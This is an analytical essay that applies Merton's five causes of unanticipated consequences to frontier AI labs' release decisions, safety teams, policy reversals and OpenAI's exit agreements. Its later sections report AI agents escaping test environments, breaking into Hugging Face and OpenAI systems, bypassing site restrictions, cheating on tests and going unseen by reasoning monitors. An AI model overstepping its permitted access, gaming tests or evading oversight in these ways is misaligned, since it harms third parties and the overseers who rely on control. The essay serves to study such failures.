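# Why frontier AI labs' decisions go wrong: Merton's causes of unanticipated consequences applied to releases, safety teams and policy reversals

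## Merton's five causes and the companies they are applied to

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton published *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, a short paper on why people who act deliberately so often get results they did not foresee. He named five causes: ignorance, error, pressing immediate interests, basic values, and public predictions that change what they predict.

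Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, make an unusually good test of Merton's list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI research arm) pay specialists to predict what a new model might do, and they publish rules for acting on the findings. Some of their decisions have still gone wrong, and their leaders have had to reverse others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. If he is right, it is worth knowing why the builders' choices go wrong.

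### What the 1936 paper covers

Merton used "purposive action" to mean conduct that involves a motive and therefore a choice between alternatives. Such action need not be rational, and its result does not prove whether it was, because someone can choose the best means the evidence supports and still fail, or follow a hunch and succeed. A model release that ends badly therefore does not by itself prove that the people who approved it used poor judgement.

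An unanticipated consequence can be desirable, and one of Merton's own examples, taken from Adam Smith, is an unforeseen benefit. *That's important, but* (2023), a study of how computer science researchers think about the side effects of their work, points out that later writers have mostly replaced his word "unanticipated" with "unintended". Everything unanticipated is unintended, but people can also foresee a result they do not want and go ahead anyway, and Merton's causes do not cover that case.

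Merton distinguished the separate acts of individuals from the formally organised action of a group with a common purpose. He expected organised action to be easier to study because forming an organisation ordinarily involves "an explicit statement of purpose and procedure", which an analyst can compare with the outcome. AI labs have published many such statements, some of them twenty pages long with dated change logs.

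Merton limited the paper mainly to isolated acts and left aside how acts combine into a system, because covering whole systems would have added complications. This omission matters for AI labs because one company's release changes the situation in which its rivals decide.

### The five causes

Ignorance comes first because people cannot foresee more than the knowledge available to them allows. Merton added that ignorance is partly a choice, because time and effort are scarce, people have to act before their information is complete, and anyone who stopped to learn everything relevant would never act.

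Error can occur in judging the present situation, inferring what will follow, choosing a course of action or carrying it out. Merton's example is habit. A procedure that has worked many times becomes automatic, and the person following it stops noticing that it worked only under certain conditions.

Merton called the third cause the "imperious immediacy of interest". The actor wants an immediate, foreseen result so badly that he doesn't consider any further consequences. For example, Adam Smith's investor looks only for the most profitable use of his capital, but an "invisible hand" leads him to raise society's income without intending to.

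Basic values also lead people to ignore further consequences, because a principle makes the action feel necessary. Merton's example comes from Max Weber's study of the Protestant ethic. Believers worked hard and consumed little because their faith demanded it, and the wealth they accumulated wore away the asceticism that had created it.

Public prediction is the odd one out, because the trouble lies in how other people respond and not in how the actor thinks. A forecast, once public, becomes part of the situation it describes, and people who hear it may act so that it fails. Predicting the return of Halley's comet does nothing to the comet's orbit. Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers, by contrast, helped to spread labour organisation, and collective bargaining then slowed the very development he had predicted. (Merton took up the reverse case, the forecast that comes true because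 people believe it, in a paper of 1948.)

Merton called these "factors" and wrote that none of them explains a concrete case by itself. In an imaginary lab, for example, managers bring a launch forward because a rival is about to announce something (interest). The testers therefore get two weeks instead of the six they wanted, and they miss a dangerous ability (ignorance). Nobody worries much, because the last launch on a short schedule went fine (error). None of the three is the sole cause, but one can still ask which mattered most and whether the answer changes with the kind of decision.

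Sociologists do not quite agree that there are five causes. Merton's discussion of ignorance includes a passage on chance consequences, which arise from so many interacting forces that nobody could predict them. Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, says there are five sources but lists six, with complexity as a separate source between ignorance and error. The publisher's summary of Mica (2018), *Sociology as Analysis of the Unintended*, gives the conventional account as "ignorance, error and complexity", which includes complexity but omits interests, values and predictions. No later debate settled the matter. Mica found that sociologists had accepted, extended, absorbed, redirected or abandoned the classification, mostly without referring to one another's refinements.

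Merton counted five causes and placed complexity under ignorance. This arrangement is worth keeping because someone at a lab still has to ask whether more testing would have supplied the missing knowledge. If complexity were a separate cause, the lab could attribute almost any bad surprise to it and look no further.

Nobody seems to have applied the five causes to AI companies' decisions before, so no earlier study supports the matches made here between causes and particular lab decisions. *That's important, but* uses Merton's vocabulary to describe individual researchers. The Orange Pill Wiki entry *Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Action* discusses the causes in connection with AI's effects on society at large. The closest work in subject is *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*'s series on developments in the law, which examines why corporate governance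 tools have failed to stop "amoral drift" at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. It explains the failure by company structure and the pressures of the American technology industry.

### Who decides on a release

A release can take several forms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) requires a review of every frontier model that the company plans to offer to outsiders. It also requires a review of agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that go well beyond earlier ones, even if only OpenAI's staff will use them. Some changes to an existing model also require a review, such as publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

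At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results, judges whether the planned safeguards are enough and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. Under OpenAI's framework, the group explicitly cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse the chief executive's decisions.

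Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final say to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They approve the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models every three to six months, and decide the development and release plans that follow. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that chooses part of the board. The board and the Trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already impose much of the risk.

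Google discloses less. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum inside Google DeepMind approves model releases. A separate council of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises on the long-term prospects and dangers of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work. The governance section of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a single paragraph that describes responsibilities as clearly defined but names nobody who holds them.

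At Anthropic a safety official shares the decision, while at OpenAI the safety group only advises. In both companies the chief executive, who is also responsible for revenue and for the company's position against its rivals, weighs the risk. That is enough for Merton's third cause to operate, though it does not show that it ever did. These documents describe a procedure, which is poor evidence of what people were thinking when they made a decision.

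### What safety teams and safety frameworks do

"Safety team" covers several different jobs. OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments, describes research on AI systems that reliably follow human intent, and separately its platform safety teams, which write the usage rules, monitor how models behave in use, and act against abuse. OpenAI also advertised for a head of preparedness, whose duties SiliconANGLE (2025) listed as working out how a model could lead to severe harm, testing for the abilities involved, setting risk thresholds, and determining when a model needs more safeguards or a restricted release. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team imitates malicious users to find failures that standard tests miss, and completed more than 350 exercises in 2025.

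These differences matter when a company disbands a team or merges it into another. Losing the people who test next month's model can affect its launch, while the loss of people who study how to control much more capable systems may have no visible effect for years, so it is easier to overlook.

A safety framework is a lab's published policy linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September, and METR has since counted twelve developers with one. The policies all work in much the same way. The company picks a kind of severe harm, such as a biological attack, and defines a capability threshold as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to contribute to it. Staff test models against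 the threshold, and a model that reaches it must have stronger safeguards.

A model crosses one of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy if it gives significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree who want to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI has two levels. A "High" model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. Google adds alert thresholds slightly below its main ones, in case a model crosses a main threshold between two rounds of testing.

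Capability thresholds reduce the room for ignorance and error but don't eliminate it, because applying them takes judgement. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had yet to release, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. That conclusion depended on how much doubt OpenAI would tolerate, and the company drew on expert opinion as well as test scores to reach it. Google acknowledges in its framework that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

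The frameworks began as voluntary promises and have since gained some legal weight. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, they served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI now has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European requirements. It refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for who decides on a deployment.

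### Three kinds of decision

The most visible kind of decision is whether to release a model now, later, to a few customers or not at all. Holding a model back counts as much as releasing it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The pause is purposive action in Merton's sense, and it too may have results that nobody at the company foresaw.

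Changes to safety teams are harder to follow from outside. A company may found a team, dissolve it, move its leader to other work or decide how much computing power it gets. It may announce a new team prominently, but outsiders often learn of the other changes from people who have left the company.

Policy reversals are the best documented of these decisions. The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, in February 2026, withdrew the unconditional form of that commitment. Not every revision is a reversal. Anthropic lists an April 2026 change that only clarified an ambiguous definition of how fast AI research would have to speed up to cross a threshold. Other changes are harder to classify. In May 2025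 the company amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It described the revision as minor, but a reader who wanted that protection might call it a small reversal.

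## Telling whether a bad outcome was foreseen, and which cause produced it

Merton's causes apply only to results that the decision-makers did not foresee, so an analyst first has to establish whether they foresaw the result. This is hard to do from outside, because the decision-makers have reasons to remember the decision favorably, and everyone else judges it already knowing how it turned out.

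### Results that people foresee and accept

In 2015 the public administration scholar Frank de Zwart argued that social scientists had lost sight of consequences that are foreseen but not intended, because they had shifted from Merton's word "unanticipated" to "unintended". Merton contributed to the shift by treating the two words as synonyms in a 1968 book. De Zwart's Google Scholar search returned 110,000 hits for "unintended consequences" and 15,100 for "unanticipated consequences".

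De Zwart sorted results into four categories by whether the actor intended them and whether the actor anticipated them. If the actor both intended and anticipated a result, the plan worked. If the actor did neither, the result is the kind Merton studied. De Zwart thought nobody can intend a result without anticipating it, so the category of intended but unanticipated results is empty. The fourth category is results the actor anticipated and did not want but accepted anyway, which de Zwart called "permitted outcomes". For example, a doctor who prescribes a drug with known side effects permits those side effects.

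In 2010 China recorded 118 newborn boys for every 100 girls. Researchers often describe the gap as an unintended consequence of the one-child policy. De Zwart cites evidence that officials had expected it. They kept the policy, banned public debate about the sex ratio and told local officials to teach gender equality.

De Zwart also drew on Daniel Ellsberg, the defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War. Ellsberg argued in 1972 that military and civilian specialists had told the presidents in striking detail where their decisions on Vietnam would lead, and that the presidents went ahead because the alternatives looked worse in the short run. He rejected as a myth the quagmire account that most Americans believed, in which each president took one more small step, thinking it would be enough, and the steps added up to a war none of them would have chosen.

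The quagmire story suited the presidents because it let them present a choice as an accident and avoid an argument about blame. De Zwart pointed out that critics gain from such stories too. An analyst who discovers something that nobody foresaw looks clever, and if ignorance was the cause, the remedy is more knowledge and better advice, which analysts can supply. AI companies and outside researchers have similar incentives. A company that expresses regret for an unforeseen problem is blamed less than one that weighed the harm and went ahead, and a researcher who blames missing knowledge can offer to run the missing tests.

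De Zwart thought ignorance was an especially weak default explanation when an organisation's job is to forecast. Frontier labs are more like a government department, which can at least try to foresee what its choices will lead to, than like thousands of separate households, which cannot be expected to foresee the combined effect of theirs.

Permitting a harm is different from using it to achieve a goal. In a standard example from moral philosophy, one bomber pilot attacks civilians to spread terror, and another attacks a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die. Both pilots foresee the deaths, but only the terror bomber needs them. Many philosophers think this difference matters morally, though some doubt it. Here, a harm that the plan depends on should be counted as an intended result.

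De Zwart's table leaves out how likely the actor thought the result was. Someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win without expecting to. Warnings inside an AI lab are often uncertain too. A tester thinks a model might help an attacker, but nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is. It seems reasonable to call a result permitted if the people deciding treated that specific result as a real possibility and went ahead. A general remark that AI is dangerous should not be enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. If that counted as foresight, every later accident at OpenAI would be a permitted outcome.

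### Attributing results and purposes

Merton also warned that an analyst may credit an action with a result that would have happened anyway. His example was the question of how much Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, contributed to the spread of organised crime. With AI labs, the difficulty of identifying the cause depends on the kind of decision. When a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the chatbot flatter its users, engineers could compare it with the version it replaced. The effects of safety researchers leaving OpenAI in 2024 are harder to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened if they had stayed.

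It is also hard to know what the actor intended. Merton gave the example of a rider who is thrown from his horse and says he was "simply dismounting". An organisation's written statement of purpose helps, but Merton noted that stated goals are not always the true ones. His final check was whether the action, the actor, the situation and the supposed purpose make sense together.

Unlike the rider, who claims to have planned an accident, executives at AI companies are more often tempted to say they didn't know about a plan that embarrassed the company. Both kinds of claim are made after the outcome, so statements made before it deserve more weight.

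### Hindsight and a lopsided record

An analyst who heeds de Zwart's warning can make the opposite mistake, because a bad outcome looks more foreseeable once it has happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reports experiments, first published in 1975, in which students in Israel read a 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and four possible endings. One group was told nothing about which ending had occurred. Four other groups were each told that a different ending was the true one, so three of the four had false information. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the description.

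In Fischhoff's experiment, students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. False endings had a similar effect. The estimated chance of a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students who believed it had happened. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times with four different events, which gave 24 comparisons. The reported ending looked more likely in all 24, by between 3.6 and 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average.

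Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The description mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won found this highly relevant, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won found it much less so. Likewise, when someone reads a lab's old memos after a scandal, the memo that fits the scandal stands out.

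Fischhoff then told another 80 students the ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. The average gap shrank only to 9.2 points. A further 94 students guessed the answers of people who had not known the ending, and the gap was 8.7 points. Their task resembles that of an outsider judging what a lab's managers could have foreseen.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat this work and one success, in which Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people. The size of the effect is uncertain, but an analyst can guard against it with little effort by relying on documents dated before the outcome and looking for warnings that did not come true as well as the one that did.

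False alarms and warnings that labs heeded are difficult to find. An employee has a reason to leak a warning that came true, but not one that proved false, and a delay that prevented an accident rarely makes the news. The public record therefore overrepresents failures, and probably also correct warnings that were ignored.

Labs also control most of the evidence. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew about the incident for months and disclosed it only after independent researchers had revealed it. OpenAI had also just fired three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. It was not clear what they had shared or whether it concerned such incidents. Charlie Bullock, a legal policy specialist quoted in the article, noted that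 California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a matter inside the company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. Many of the people who tell outsiders about AI labs are therefore taking a risk.

More of the available evidence about labs' decisions seems to come from OpenAI than from its rivals. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on a set of the company's internal Slack messages. Two watchdog groups compiled the "OpenAI Files" from legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts, much of it already published, according to *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025). Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it, took the company to court, where Sam Altman had to defend himself against the charge that he "stole a charity", according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman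 takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Michigan Public, 2026). A longer list of bad decisions at OpenAI than at Google may only mean that outsiders can see more of OpenAI.

Error also tends to be better documented than ignorance. Someone who misreads evidence tends to leave a written record, but nobody writes a memo about a danger they haven't thought of. Counting documented cases would therefore overstate how often error was the cause.

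### A five-step test

With these difficulties in mind, an analyst can take a decision through five steps.

1. Find the purpose that the lab stated at the time, in a source older than the result.
2. Describe the result, and check that the decision produced it.
3. List the dated warnings, and find out which of them reached the people who decided.
4. Look for the traces that each possible cause would have left.
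5. Ask whether the decision would have been different without that cause.

The third step needs care because people in the same company know different things. A tester may know about a problem that the chief executive has never heard of. In that case the chief executive was ignorant but the company as a whole was not, and it is useful to find out where the warning stopped.

Writing down in advance what each explanation predicts helps with the fourth step. The table includes permitted outcomes and competition between labs, which are not on Merton's list.

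| Explanation | What should turn up | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The first evidence of the problem dates from after the decision | An earlier test result or report that already contained it |
| Error | Deciders had the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion | They drew the right conclusion and went ahead |
| Immediate interest | Talk of a launch date, a deal or a rival, and none of later effects | A serious discussion of those later effects |
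| Basic values | Deciders treated the action as a duty | They compared costs and benefits first |
| Public prediction | People changed their behaviour after hearing a forecast | They were already behaving that way |
| Permitted outcome | Deciders discussed the result, disliked it and accepted it | No specific warning reached them |
| Competition | Leaders said at the time that they would choose otherwise if rivals did too | They made the same choice when no rival was close |

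Immediate interest and permitted outcomes are the easiest to confuse. In both cases a lab might release a model early to beat a rival. With immediate interest, Merton's third cause, the managers never consider the later consequences. If they do consider them and decide that the launch is worth the harm, they have permitted the harm. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the managers discussed, but they may not have recorded it, especially at a company with careful lawyers, so a lack of records is weak evidence for either.

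The fifth step is to judge what would have happened without the suspected cause, so its result can never be certain. The best substitute is to look at a similar decision the same people made when that cause was absent, such as an earlier launch with no competing rival. Sometimes either of two causes would have been enough to produce the outcome. For example, a lab might have had too little time to test a model, and might have misread the results even with more time. Imagining only one cause removed would then leave the outcome unchanged, so the analyst has to imagine both removed.

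### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 OpenAI's leaders and a journalist gave conflicting accounts of how much the leaders had known about the company's exit paperwork. OpenAI pays its staff largely in equity that vests, or becomes the employee's own, over time. In its first report, on 17 May, Vox revealed that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI, and that those who refused could lose all their vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars. Even admitting that the agreement existed breached it, which is one reason outsiders know so little about earlier departures.

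Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in any of its documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

Kelsey Piper's follow-up for Vox, published on 22 May 2024, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity. These stripped departing employees of their vested equity unless they signed a general release within 60 days. Other clauses let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and choose who could take part in the occasional sales where staff sell their equity for cash. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, had signed a termination letter that stated the 60-day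 condition in plain language.

Piper also showed that in two cases OpenAI gave departing employees seven days to sign the paperwork. When one of them asked for another two weeks, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and said the company was doing things by the book. Another departing employee refused to sign and found a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him instead that he would be unable to sell it.

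OpenAI reversed the policy the same day. It promised never to take away vested equity, removed the non-disparagement clauses from its standard paperwork and released former employees from the clauses they had signed, unless those clauses bound both sides. It did not promise that people who refused to sign could take part in future equity sales, though a spokesperson said former employees had always been eligible and the company did not expect this to change.

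The record is weakest on stated purpose, because OpenAI never publicly explained what the clause was for. Merton's final check helps here, because a threat to someone's savings, attached to a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, makes sense as a way to keep former employees quiet and is hard to explain otherwise.

Leavers came under heavy pressure to sign, and the company suffered a public scandal. At least those who drafted and enforced the terms intended the pressure, because the threat worked by creating it. The scandal is a better candidate for an unanticipated consequence, since nothing in Piper's account suggests that anybody at OpenAI predicted it.

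Altman signed a document containing the clause thirteen months before he said he had not known about it, but he may not have read the clause, since chief executives sign many documents without reading them closely. Kwon's position is harder to explain, since the letter he signed stated the condition openly. He told staff in a message that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. Departing employees had complained to company representatives, but no published evidence shows that the complaints reached Altman. When Piper asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologized but did not answer the question.

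There is evidence for several causes. Altman's account points to ignorance. Kwon's talk of a "catch" suggests the kind of error Merton associated with habit, in which staff sent out the same paperwork for five years because they always had. Habit may well explain the standard letters, but it is a poor explanation for the new threat made to the leaver who hired a lawyer, because somebody had to think of that threat. An interest in keeping former staff quiet explains both the letters and the new threat. Basic values do not explain the policy, since OpenAI did not defend it as a matter of principle and said that the wording did not reflect its values.

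The timing of OpenAI's reversal counts against ignorance as the whole explanation for the company's use of the clause. By Kwon's account, people in the company had known about the clause for about a month before the first Vox report, but OpenAI was still using the old wording when the report appeared. It announced a full reversal within five days. A month is not long for rewriting legal documents, and Kwon said the company had been working on a fix as quickly as it could. Even so, the full reversal came only after the report. The timing doesn't show whether Altman himself would have dropped the clause if he had known about it sooner.

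Later testimony has not settled how much Altman knew about the exit agreements. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, declared in a court filing that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew. Markov had gone to work for Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if the lawsuit succeeded. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegation. The judge refused to accept the brief containing his declaration, saying that it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues then before the court. The case went to trial a year later, and KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury found for OpenAI after its lawyers argued that Musk had sued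 too late, an argument unrelated to what Altman knew about the agreements. An email or cover note explaining the clause to Altman before he signed would be much better evidence, but Vox's reports included nothing of the kind.

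## Ignorance about what a model can do

Whatever Altman knew about OpenAI's exit agreements, somebody at the company had written the clause, but even the people who trained a new AI model may not know what it can do. Merton was writing about human conduct, but his account of ignorance fits these models well.

### Why people lack the knowledge they need

Merton started with the fact that social scientists who study behaviour mostly find associations that hold on average. The same act can therefore have a range of results, and even someone who knows the probability of each cannot tell which one will follow in a given case. People also have to predict from past cases, which never match the present one exactly, and a small difference can matter a great deal.

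Tests of AI models also give only probabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests that gave models very hard hacking tasks and left nearby security systems within reach as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went for the bait in 56% of tests, but no one can tell from that rate what it will do in the next test. Astra, a newer model, never went for the bait, but a clean record can hide rare failures. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test runs without misbehaving. If a lab then runs that model a million times, it should expect around 10,000 failures.

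Merton suggested that chance consequences should perhaps be treated separately from those of ordinary ignorance, because they depend on too many details for anyone to predict, however well informed.

Merton added that when people have to act before they know the facts, it makes no difference whether the situation demands immediate action or only seems to. A company's self-imposed deadline can therefore keep its staff as ignorant as a real emergency would.

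Learning also takes time away from other things, and Merton remarked that an economy of social engineers would be no more practical than an economy of laundrymen. But he criticised people eager to act who used this argument to excuse learning almost nothing before they acted.

### "If we had known enough"

Merton complained in a footnote that most writers on unanticipated consequences blamed ignorance alone. Saying after a failure that "if we had known enough, we would have seen it coming" is a tautology, because "enough" just means enough to see it coming. It is true of every surprise, so a company that writes it in an incident report learns nothing from it about that particular incident.

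Attributing a bad decision to ignorance is useful only if we name the particular fact that was missing, who could have learned it before the decision, and what that would have taken. Some facts were impossible for anyone to learn in time, while others were available but nobody paid for the test or read the logs. In a large organisation, one team also knows facts that the people deciding do not, and learning them may take only a phone call.

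### What OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

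OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses by itself. Staff wanted to measure the models' full capability, so they left off the protections included in customers' versions. On 21 July, OpenAI first disclosed its part in the attack in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026), which described the test environment as "highly isolated". Staff had therefore accepted that the models would attempt attacks, but only inside a closed space. They do not seem to have expected an attack on another company, which resulted from a test meant to reduce ignorance about what the models could do.

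OpenAI had earlier warnings. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) discloses that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. Axios reported that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. On 4 July the agents caused an outage. The security team repaired the affected service and testing resumed, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

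The choice of victim was close to a chance consequence. The agents were searching for answers to test questions, and what one agent found changed what the others tried. Nobody could have predicted in June that they would end up at Hugging Face. This general kind of event was much easier to foresee, since models have been cheating on tests for at least a decade. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR had concluded in May that models at four companies, including OpenAI, could start operating on a small scale outside their developers' control.

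Nobody, including the software's supplier, knew about the security flaws that let the models out. But when OpenAI reviewed the software afterwards, its models found further flaws, so the company could probably have run the same search before the test.

OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these evaluations. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI had concentrated on internal use of its models and on its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Monitoring also takes computing power, and the broader system OpenAI has since introduced adds roughly 20% to the amount used by the models it watches. This is very close to Merton's economic point, since OpenAI had limited attention and allocated it badly.

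OpenAI calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But investigators had already improved those monitors using what they learned from the incident, so the versions available in early July might have done worse. Fischhoff's students had similar trouble ignoring an outcome they already knew.

The late-May observation is the clearest case of knowledge that existed within OpenAI but did not spread. By contrast, on-call staff saw the 27 June alert but misjudged it, which Merton would have called error. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and said in a blog post the same day that they should have.

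Better knowledge would probably have changed the outcome, because OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, once its security team saw how far the agents had got. Most of this account comes from OpenAI, and ignorance is the least embarrassing explanation. But OpenAI would have had little reason to volunteer the late-May observation if it were only looking for an excuse.

After the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then resumed the work gradually. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model as capable as Sol is trained or tested with tools. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Under that rule, the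 staff on call on 27 June would have had to justify continuing.

### Pausing work on Astra

When OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra on 7 August, it also explained its Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and monitored the model wherever it ran as an agent.

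The company acted the day after staff concluded that they could not rule the level out. In June and July, testing had continued unless somebody could show that something was wrong, but with Astra, part of the work stopped until somebody could show that it was secure. The attack surely contributed to the change, and it is hard to say how OpenAI would have treated the same doubt in a quieter summer.

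In further testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but staff worried that it might have seen the answers in training. They built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra did far better on it than Sol. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and that the new safeguards were good enough for release.

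The doubt lasted less than four weeks. The delay led to a definite answer and allowed time to strengthen the safeguards. OpenAI described the wider slowdown in its research as very costly but gave no figure.

### Unintended actions at Anthropic

In mid-August, Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

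On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each session. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, which that scan had missed. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. They then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

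The evidence of the January incident had therefore been in Anthropic's files for about seven months. A search would have found it, but nobody had looked. Anthropic had also been mistaken about the test environment. The same outside partner had built all the evaluations involved. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

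*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) reported that Claude had, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the actions had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier incidents, so they do not refute what it had said in August, but they do make its confidence look premature.

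Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Access will stay off until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring measures, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), on a Korean developers' forum. Anthropic also thought clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, though it conceded that people give Claude ambiguous tasks every day.

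Cutting off internet access during tests limits the damage a model can do while staff don't know what it is capable of. It does little to reduce their ignorance, because they also need to know how Claude behaves on the live web, where customers use it. The precaution also works only if the connection is off, and in Anthropic's earlier incidents and in OpenAI's, the people running the tests mistakenly believed it was.

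### When a test is worth its cost

A simple calculation illustrates Merton's point about scarce time. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and releasing it with the flaw would do 200 units of harm. The expected harm is 5% of 200, or 10 units. An extra test would catch 80% of such flaws, but the delay would do 5 units of harm. If the lab fixes whatever the test finds, the expected harm from the flaw falls from 10 units to 2. The test is worth running because it prevents 8 units of expected harm and the delay causes only 5.

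In general, a test is worth running when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

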